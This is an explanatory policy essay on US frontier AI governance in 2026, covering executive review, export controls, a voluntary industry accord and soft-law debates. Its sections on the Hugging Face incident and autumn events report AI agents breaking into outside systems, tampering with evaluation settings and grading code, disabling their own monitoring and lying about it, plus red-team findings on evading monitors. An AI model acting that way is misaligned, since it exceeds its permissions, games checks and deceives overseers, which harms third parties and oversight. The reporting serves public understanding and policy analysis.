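While three states were writing safety frameworks into law, the federal government was trying to get frontier models tested without a statute. It had done this on a small scale in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it finds, but it cannot stop a release.

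### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic chose to restrict access itself, so the restriction was the kind of private precaution that Thierer had exempted from his criticism in 2016.

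In May, administration officials floated the idea of approving AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Thierer and Chilson had opposed that approach in 2023. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, was milder. It set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days for frontier models, and its text ruled out treating the review as a licensing system.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the administration took the much more forceful step of using its export control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic found the ban so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned to general use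 weeks later, with tighter safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

On June 14 Chilson and Thierer published *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI?" Whatever Just Happened to Anthropic*. Both had long opposed an FDA for AI, so the comparison was severe. The article criticized what the government had done to Anthropic, not model testing.

A month later, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute developed the same comparison in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño argued that nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government had justified the controls with verbal evidence, and no report of an expert evaluation had appeared. The industry had no warning that officials might use export controls this way. The public learned of the alleged flaw in Fable's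 safeguards from the press, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

Londoño called the result a "licensing system in disguise". He considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but thinks it would at least have some protections this process lacked. An agency authorised by Congress to vet models would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks. Companies and scientists could criticise those reasons, a company could appeal, and the statute would limit the agency's powers.

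He may expect too much of a formal process. In the same article he complains that the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for clearly political motives, so a statute evidently does not guarantee neutral decisions. But a statute does make a bad decision easier to identify and challenge, which is probably enough for his comparison to hold.

Londoño also inferred that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The case he describes is poor evidence for that. Anthropic claims that it worked with officials to test the model and that they assured it the model was safe. If so, the government imposed the controls on a company that had cooperated, and cooperation offered little protection. GPT-5.6 is better evidence, since OpenAI agreed to wait after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and only its executives can know.

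As a remedy, he wanted Congress to create a statutory system with clear criteria that applied only to significant risks, put checks on the officials who ran it, and left room for industry-led development. His movement had usually recommended informal governance because Congress was too slow, but he asked Congress to hurry because informal governance had become too powerful. John Bailey had supported a disclosure law for a different reason, the pacing problem.

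A law that only created a fair review would solve only part of the problem Londoño raises. The administration used its power under export law against Anthropic, and he notes that it could use other powers the same way, such as declaring a company a supply chain risk. Unless Congress restricted those powers too, a company could pass the review and still lose its product.

Londoño accepts that the government may have legitimate concerns about a frontier model and wants a process that can respond to them. He objects to the compulsion behind a nominally voluntary review and to the absence of any published standard. The administration completed a framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it, so the second problem persisted.

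### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

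According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, building on the work of other agents. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Other companies had this problem too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

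To their credit, companies disclosed many of these incidents themselves, but sometimes very late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

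The incidents exposed a gap in the federal approach. A review just before release is a reasonable way to check whether customers could misuse a model. It is much less useful against harm that occurs while the developer is still testing, and in these incidents the tests themselves led to the break-ins. Preventing such harm requires good security inside the company and someone who can tell whether it works.

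On September 3, the lead sponsors of the state frontier AI laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They argued that much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably keep models from going rogue. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement instead of legislation.

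### What the six companies signed

On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a document with one page of text and one of signatures. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The first title is therefore misleading, because the document is not about machines that surpass human intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

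Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of July 2023, did not sign. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so promises about controlling frontier models matter less for it than for the other five.

The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes in some detail:

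- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** Staff verify that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems they identify.
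- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to the measures in the meantime.

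The structure resembles how a listed company checks its accounts. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check the managers, an outside firm checks the result, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. If one group makes a mistake or hides something, another may notice.

The promise of an outside audit is the most significant part of the Joint Commitment. Only Illinois requires one by law, starting in 2028, but six companies have now accepted the principle voluntarily. TRUSTe's experience with privacy seals is a reason to care who chooses and pays the auditor. According to Mascellino's account of the terms, the companies made no promise about either.

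Thierer's objection to compulsory audits, that no metric gives the correct amount of safety, applies to voluntary ones too. An auditor can establish that a company's monitoring works as designed and still have no basis for calling the design adequate. This is a central complaint of Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The regular meetings could in time produce the missing standards, but until they do, each company largely decides what its auditor will measure it against.

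The accord is weaker than a safety framework such as OpenAI's in one respect, because its four layers establish who should check a company's controls but do not set a point at which the company has to stop.

The board committee is also not entirely new, because OpenAI's framework already provided for one that hears directly from safety staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a committee should make warnings harder to ignore, but it is evidently not enough if the warnings do not reach it or if it does not act on them.

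### Who could enforce it

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He expected the government to "nab" people who used AI for harm, and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

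That omission matters because the FTC was the main enforcer behind the internet privacy codes. The accord leaves intact the FTC's power to punish a signatory that lies about its audits. But the agency would have to choose to act against companies whose self-policing the president had just praised, and then prove that they had breached fairly general language.

State law may provide stronger enforcement. A company that takes the four layers seriously would have good reason to write them into its safety framework, and if it did, California's attorney general could hold the company to them under SB 53. The accord would then have legal force in California that it lacks under federal law.

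Private lawsuits may also constrain developers. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California statute on unauthorised access to computer data. They also cited the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that the agents had acted on their own. If courts accept this argument, a developer will have a strong financial reason to control its agents, whatever voluntary commitments it has signed.

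Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public had already warned investors that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, which gives outsiders some protection against false claims about safety, but none against a danger that the company has honestly described.

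### Cato's approval and the critics

The people who made the agreement disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei, who had been calling for a slower pace of frontier development, and Zuckerberg both described it to reporters as only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, seemed to regard it as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. The vice president likewise praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

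Cato responded favourably two weeks later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) described the commitment as a path toward a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. He judged it "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Londoño went further than the movement's usual general praise for soft law, because he approved of much of a specific document meant to control dangerous capabilities. This was qualified approval from one writer, and it didn't require him to share Amodei's view of the dangers. But it shows that a libertarian opponent of AI licensing could welcome a code concerned with hacking, biological weapons and alignment.

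His approval is compatible with his attack on the federal review in July. That review allowed officials to keep a model off the market without publishing a reason. Under the accord, companies run the controls and choose how to meet their promises, and no official decides whether a model may go on sale. But the signatories had all seen what the government did to Anthropic in June, so some may have felt less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests.

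Londoño did not think the accord made legislation unnecessary. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) had assessed a federal framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. He argued that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it was a single statute that overrode state rules. Thierer had made much the same argument to Congress in 2025. Both men were prepared to accept a federal law on frontier AI, partly to get rid of state laws.

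Critics of self-regulation disagree with each other about what should replace it. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, mainly wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. An audit alone does not ensure this, because a company can have excellent controls and use them to pursue its own commercial interests. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory government standards.

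The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that soft law is useful, but only as a temporary measure. It warns that treating soft law as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments" without enforceable accountability. The 2023 White House pledges were also meant to be temporary, but three years later the White House was collecting signatures on another set.

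Thierer's account of the pacing problem explains part of the delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. He also said consensus was elusive. This is close to what Thierer predicted for AI legislation.

The absence of a statute is weak evidence that one was impossible. Congress was slow, but Trump also preferred soft law and opposed new AI rules, so legislators had little reason to expect him to sign any. He softened his language a little in November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

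### What the autumn added

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter guardrails. Within a month, new evidence emerged about the layer the others depend on, a company's own monitoring of its models.

On October 22 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI had given two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, three weeks of deep access to attack the system it uses to monitor its internal agents. They studied the system as it stood on July 21, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when their testing began, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs at all. In these runs a model learns by trial and error from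 rewards, and an agent can take many actions.

Both supporters and critics of voluntary governance can cite this result. OpenAI, a well-funded leading developer with a detailed safety framework, had left a large part of its training unmonitored, and an outsider could not have discovered this by reading the framework. But OpenAI also invited the testers in and allowed METR to publish serious criticism of it. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as it explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

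The review is therefore a good argument for thorough outside testing. Two researchers with three weeks of access found gaps that a review of documents would probably have missed. A company can satisfy the accord with an auditor who does much less, because the signatories did not agree on a minimum level of access. METR could also examine only what OpenAI chose to show it, and OpenAI could decline to invite it back.

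OpenAI itself reported a further difficulty on October 20, when it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it. Auditors of AI developers have to consider that the product might interfere with the controls, in addition to the usual worry that employees will.

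California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state claims that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

Of the events of 2026, this lawsuit is the closest to how the movement says government should deal with harm. Officials did not require OpenAI to get permission for its tests and acted after something had gone wrong. The case may also establish what precautions are reasonable, which neither the federal review nor the accord had done in public. One drawback, which Ball had pointed out, is that a judge or jury without special knowledge of AI may have to set the standard.

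### A proposal for agreed limits

In early December several of the companies adopted another code, the Dumfries House Principles, which sets out ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British and American relations, drafted the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed it. This code is easier to regard as voluntary than the White House accord because the king cannot impose export controls, but signatories also face less pressure to keep following it if they lose interest.

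On November 30, Altman and Brockman had made a much more demanding proposal, that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

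Such an agreement would address the worry about pausing alone that led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February. If every leading laboratory accepts the same limit, none falls behind the others by respecting it. But a laboratory that cheats or stays outside the agreement could gain a great deal, so the agreement would need a measure of capability that outsiders can check.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

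perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since lower scores mean better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going below it.

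Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve. A number leaves less room than Anthropic's old thresholds did for argument about whether a company has crossed a line. But two laboratories can compare their numbers only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Someone would also have to decide what level of perplexity corresponds to what level of danger, because the formula doesn't establish that.

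Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. The later training can make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity would not register.

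Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. To stay within a limit, a laboratory could, for example, train its model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact.

These objections concern the measure, and Kaplan did not reject the idea of agreed limits. Anthropic published its own perplexity figures with the reply and offered to collaborate on the question. Even with a better measure, the laboratories might need the government's help, because a private pact to slow down AI could be challenged under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

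## Does the record oblige the movement to endorse safety frameworks?

Thierer and his colleagues recommended soft law for AI before any company had published a safety framework. The leading developers have since written frameworks, but the movement does not necessarily have to support them to show that it meant its recommendation.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind this thought can be laid out as follows:

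1. The movement recommends soft law for technologies that change faster than statutes can and whose risks are hard to predict.
2. AI is such a technology, and safety frameworks are soft law for it.
3. Safety frameworks do not differ in any relevant way from the soft law that the movement has supported elsewhere.
4. So the movement should endorse safety frameworks.

This is reconstructed from the movement's own statements, not quoted from a critic. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's position in similar terms but don't accuse him of inconsistency. They think he asks too little of government if AI acquires major military uses.

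The movement's recommendation of soft law is well documented. In his 2022 report, Thierer called soft law the "new normal" for technological governance, and he included AI. How well this record supports a conclusion about safety frameworks depends on whether the conclusion is that the movement should tolerate them, prefer them to statutes, or endorse them.

Tolerating a safety framework does not require accepting any of these steps. Someone who does accept them should prefer OpenAI's framework to a federal licence for the same models, but the steps do not establish whether that framework is better than none.

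Endorsing a safety framework also requires believing that it is a good one. Someone can believe that charities relieve poverty better than governments do and still think that a particular charity wastes its money. But if that person praised charity for years and then found fault with every charity that asked for help, friends would reasonably want to know why. Similarly, recommending soft law for AI does not commit Thierer and his colleagues to any one framework, but if they reject one, they ought to be able to say what is wrong with it.

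### One clause from OpenAI's framework

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, as excerpted by METR, OpenAI will not deploy models that reach the "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.

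The movement should like several features of this clause. OpenAI wrote it without needing any official's approval and can revise it without waiting for a legislature. The clause also does not bind competitors, so a rival that thinks OpenAI is too cautious can release its own model.

It is harder to say whether the clause demands proof of safety before release. For most models it does not, because OpenAI may release a model below the threshold without showing that its risks are small. Once tests rate a model High, OpenAI must keep it inside the company until its leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. This rule is precautionary, but it applies only after there is evidence of a specific dangerous ability. Thierer asks people who want to stop an experiment to explain why it must stop, and a test result showing such an ability is one explanation.

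The clause therefore fits the movement's own criteria well. A writer who accepted the drone privacy code would need a reason to reject this clause, and the most obvious is the delay that follows when a model crosses the threshold.

### Pressure from the White House

In 2026 the movement had a different reason to withhold its endorsement, because some supposedly voluntary measures may not have been voluntary. Two days after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary federal review, RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research centre, welcomed the order's rejection of licensing. But Stout warned that the review could become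 a gatekeeping system in practice and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

The details of the order make that worry reasonable. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the review covers. Developers are then meant to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get early access, but the order does not define the term or limit how long this stage lasts. The article adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without authority from Congress. On paper, then, a company could refuse, but the export controls that affected Anthropic ten days later showed that the administration had other ways to keep a model off the market.

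Chilson and Thierer objected to those controls although they did not share Anthropic's policy views. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes them warning even readers who "disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy" about the escalation of government intervention. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer also worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Their defense of a company they disagreed with is some evidence that their objection to jawboning is sincere.

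The objection is much stronger against the federal review than against the frameworks. Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, when it was under no threat of an order or export control. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is somewhere in between, since its signatories had seen what happened in June.

One test of whether a measure is voluntary is what happens to companies that refuse it. Honda said publicly that it had no plans to file a safety self-assessment for automated vehicles, and regulators did not punish it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Joint Commitment. If the White House invited them and they have no later trouble over contracts or exports, the commitment was probably voluntary, but if they do run into trouble, the movement will have a strong case that it was not.

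Even a clear case of jawboning would not by itself show that the resulting code is bad. If an inspector improperly threatens a restaurant and the restaurant cleans its kitchen, a writer can condemn the threat and still approve of the cleaning. But a restaurant that cleans because of a threat is less likely to keep cleaning once the inspector loses interest, and that is a good reason to trust a jawboned code less.

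### Second best to what?

A writer could also decline to endorse safety frameworks because Thierer recommended soft law only as second-best. Whether that argument works depends on which option he considered best.

If a sound statute would be best, as parts of his 2022 report suggest, there is good reason to support voluntary frameworks until Congress passes one. If it would be best to have no special rules, a framework is a burden worth accepting only to avoid something worse. Before 2025, a writer with that view could consistently have been indifferent to the frameworks, because the likely alternative was no rule at all.

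State laws have weakened that position. Large developers in California now have to publish a framework, but it is still unsettled how much of its content the company decides and how much the state does. Someone who would ideally have no rules should still prefer that the company decide. The second-best defence can therefore excuse the movement's lack of enthusiasm for frameworks, but no longer its indifference to them.

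### Accepting some codes and rejecting others

The movement's best argument against having to endorse the frameworks is that approving of a method does not mean approving of every code it produces. This is true, and the frameworks differ enough for the distinction to matter.

METR's comparison lists the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Thierer has long feared that politicians would use AI audits to push companies towards a party's idea of fairness. He could support thresholds for biological weapons and, without contradicting himself, object to a framework that he thought invited such pressure.

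This reply cannot justify rejecting all the frameworks at once. That would require a fault they all share, and the likeliest candidate is that they are too precautionary.

### Precaution inside the firm

This objection holds that a company that sets a capability threshold applies the precautionary principle to itself. But Thierer exempts private precautions from his criticism.

But a private rule can have the effects of a public one if every important company adopts it, because customers who want a less cautious model would then have no company to buy it from. The frameworks of 2025 were far from a common rule, since only nine of the twelve had capability thresholds and the companies set them at different levels. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits on capability would come much closer to one. A defender of permissionless innovation could accept OpenAI's own threshold and still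 reject a limit that all the leading laboratories promised to observe.

The dispute is also partly about facts. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want to leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that its capabilities will not advance very far. They compare AI to nuclear technology, where someone can think that governments overregulated power stations without thinking that private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

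Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous should expect capability thresholds to be a small burden. If models never reach the threshold, the company never has to delay a release and only has to run the tests. The sceptic should worry instead about false alarms, in which an ambiguous test result holds back a harmless model. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous results makes this a serious worry, and it is a reason to improve the tests. The prediction that models will stay below such thresholds has also already failed once, when OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cybersecurity level in 2026.

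### From voluntary code to statute

Free-market writers also fear that voluntary commitments will become mandatory, and they have good evidence for this. SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers two years after Anthropic wrote the first one. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as the normal course of events. Companies work out how to meet a goal, their solutions become industry best practice, and if other companies don't follow it, legislators can make it binding and add their own requirements.

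Even without legislation, Wildeford notes, best practice can become the basis of a negligence lawsuit. A court might then compare a small developer's conduct with Google's, even if the small developer never promised anything. AI developers could include a disclaimer in their frameworks, as the drone privacy code did, but a judge would not have to accept it.

The Federation of American Scientists describes how NIST's Cybersecurity Framework became compulsory for federal agencies. In 2016 officials reorganised the agencies' annual security audits around the framework's categories. The next year President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report how they were applying it. The White House budget office could cut the technology budgets of agencies that did badly. Contractors then adopted the framework because their largest customer organised its security around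 it. Private operators of critical infrastructure are generally still free to ignore it.

The federation contrasts the cybersecurity route with President Obama's failed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. It attributes the difference to the government's leverage, because officials controlled the agencies' budgets but not Facebook's. AI developers want government contracts, so the federation expects that the cybersecurity route could work again for AI, and hopes it will.

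This confirms that codes sometimes turn into law. But the objection counts against the codes only if they make law more likely, or worse, than it would otherwise have been. The history of privacy suggests the opposite in places, since both the federal children's law and California's statute followed disappointing results from self-regulation. With frontier AI, the voluntary frameworks gave legislators a lighter model than SB 1047. A writer who expects some statute to pass anyway may be glad that legislators had the companies' frameworks to work from.

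### Agreements among rivals

The remaining objection is that codes among leading firms can harm competition, either because the firms use them to keep competitors out or because the codes themselves break antitrust law.

On the law, the movement has an unusually direct answer from one of its own institutions, the Mercatus Center. In a comment for the center, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) urges the antitrust agencies to treat cooperation on AI standards and safety testing as ordinarily good for competition. Alden Abbott, who was general counsel of the FTC from 2018 to 2021, wants "safe harbors", types of agreement that the agencies say in advance they will not normally challenge. His examples of useful cooperation include common red-teaming methods, shared categories for reporting incidents, and measures to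 prevent models from producing dangerous content. His condition is that companies not use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel or excluding competitors.

ICLE, Stout's organisation, reported in a comment to the same inquiry that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and did not replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. ICLE cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may discourage them from going further. *Soft on Crime*, a law review article, describes a precedent for removing such worries informally, in which the FTC and the Justice Department used non-binding guidance to encourage competitors to work together on cybersecurity.

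Both comments recommend that the government make voluntary safety work easier. This goes beyond tolerating such work or preferring codes to statutes, since Abbott argues that this kind of cooperation can reduce harm that companies would otherwise impose on the public. But he approves of a category of safety work, not any company's framework.

Abbott's principles also show where approval should stop. Antitrust law barely applies to a single company's framework, because it involves no agreement with anyone else. Shared tests are the kind of cooperation he wants to protect. But his list of what falls outside the safe harbours begins with bare agreements on price and output, and he names the suppression of innovation among the harms antitrust law should prevent. An agreement among laboratories not to build more capable models until they meet certain conditions looks much like an output agreement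 that suppresses innovation. Its supporters would have to show that safety required it.

The exclusion of smaller firms is a more serious worry for the federal review than for the frameworks. The Just Security article argues that leading firms may welcome the review because it lets them decide with the White House who counts as a trusted partner, while smaller firms struggle to catch up. On this account, the leading firms join because they expect a reward, so the government doesn't need to threaten them. A framework that binds only the company that wrote it gives that company no such control over competitors, although the cost of testing could become a barrier if a statute required small firms to test too.

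### Is the praise for soft law tactical?

Critics who accuse the movement of inconsistency can instead argue that it consistently praises soft law when a statute looks likely and forgets about it afterwards.

Industries do sometimes behave this way. The advertising networks' privacy code lost most of its members after the threat of legislation receded. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. But this evidence is about companies, and a writer at a think tank may recommend a code for different reasons than a company has for adopting it.

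If the writers' praise of soft law were tactical, they would probably bring it up mainly when a bill was pending, lose interest in whether codes worked once the bill was dead, and turn against a code as soon as it burdened companies. The last two patterns would be stronger evidence than the first, because policy writers naturally write most when legislators are debating their subject. It would count against the charge of tactical praise if the writers reported failures that hurt their case, proposed ways to make codes stricter, or supported a statute where a code had failed.

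By that standard, the charge is fairly weak. Thierer wrote in 2020 that the main technical efforts on privacy had achieved little. With Hagemann and Huddleston, he proposed restraints on soft law rather than simply advertising it. Londoño asked Congress for a statute in 2026 because the informal process had become arbitrary.

Thierer's 2025 testimony, in which he asked Congress to override state AI laws, is the most revealing case. If soft law were mainly a way to avoid statutes, we would expect him to have promoted the companies' frameworks there, and he did not. That is evidence against the tactical reading. It is also evidence against the view that the movement is deeply attached to soft law, since its leading writer hardly used the best-developed example.

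Nobody in the movement has produced a follow-up study, like those by the FTC and outside researchers, that counts how many companies kept their word. Publishing such a study in full, including unflattering results, would be the best answer to the charge that the movement supports soft law for tactical reasons. A tactical motive would not, however, make the arguments for soft law false.

### The chemical industry's code

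Researchers can sometimes determine whether a voluntary code works, and the most instructive example comes from outside digital technology. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

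The code somewhat resembles a safety framework. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution level that companies had to meet. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year, and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members but never had.

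In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), business school professors Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms took part in Responsible Care, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

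A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A facility's total for the year was

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆,

where e is the number of pounds emitted and w is the weight. They took the weights from the federal rules on accidental spills. A company must report a spill of one pound of arsenic but only a spill of 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

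Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year, the researchers therefore estimated E*, the emissions expected from a facility of a given size. The standardised gap between a facility's actual emissions, E, and E* showed whether it was dirty or clean for its type. The researchers averaged these gaps across each firm's facilities and tested whether members closed them faster than other firms. They controlled for the firm's size, its focus on chemicals and how well known it was, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised the name.

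Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The researchers were therefore cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, and the decline sped up after 1990 among firms outside the code.

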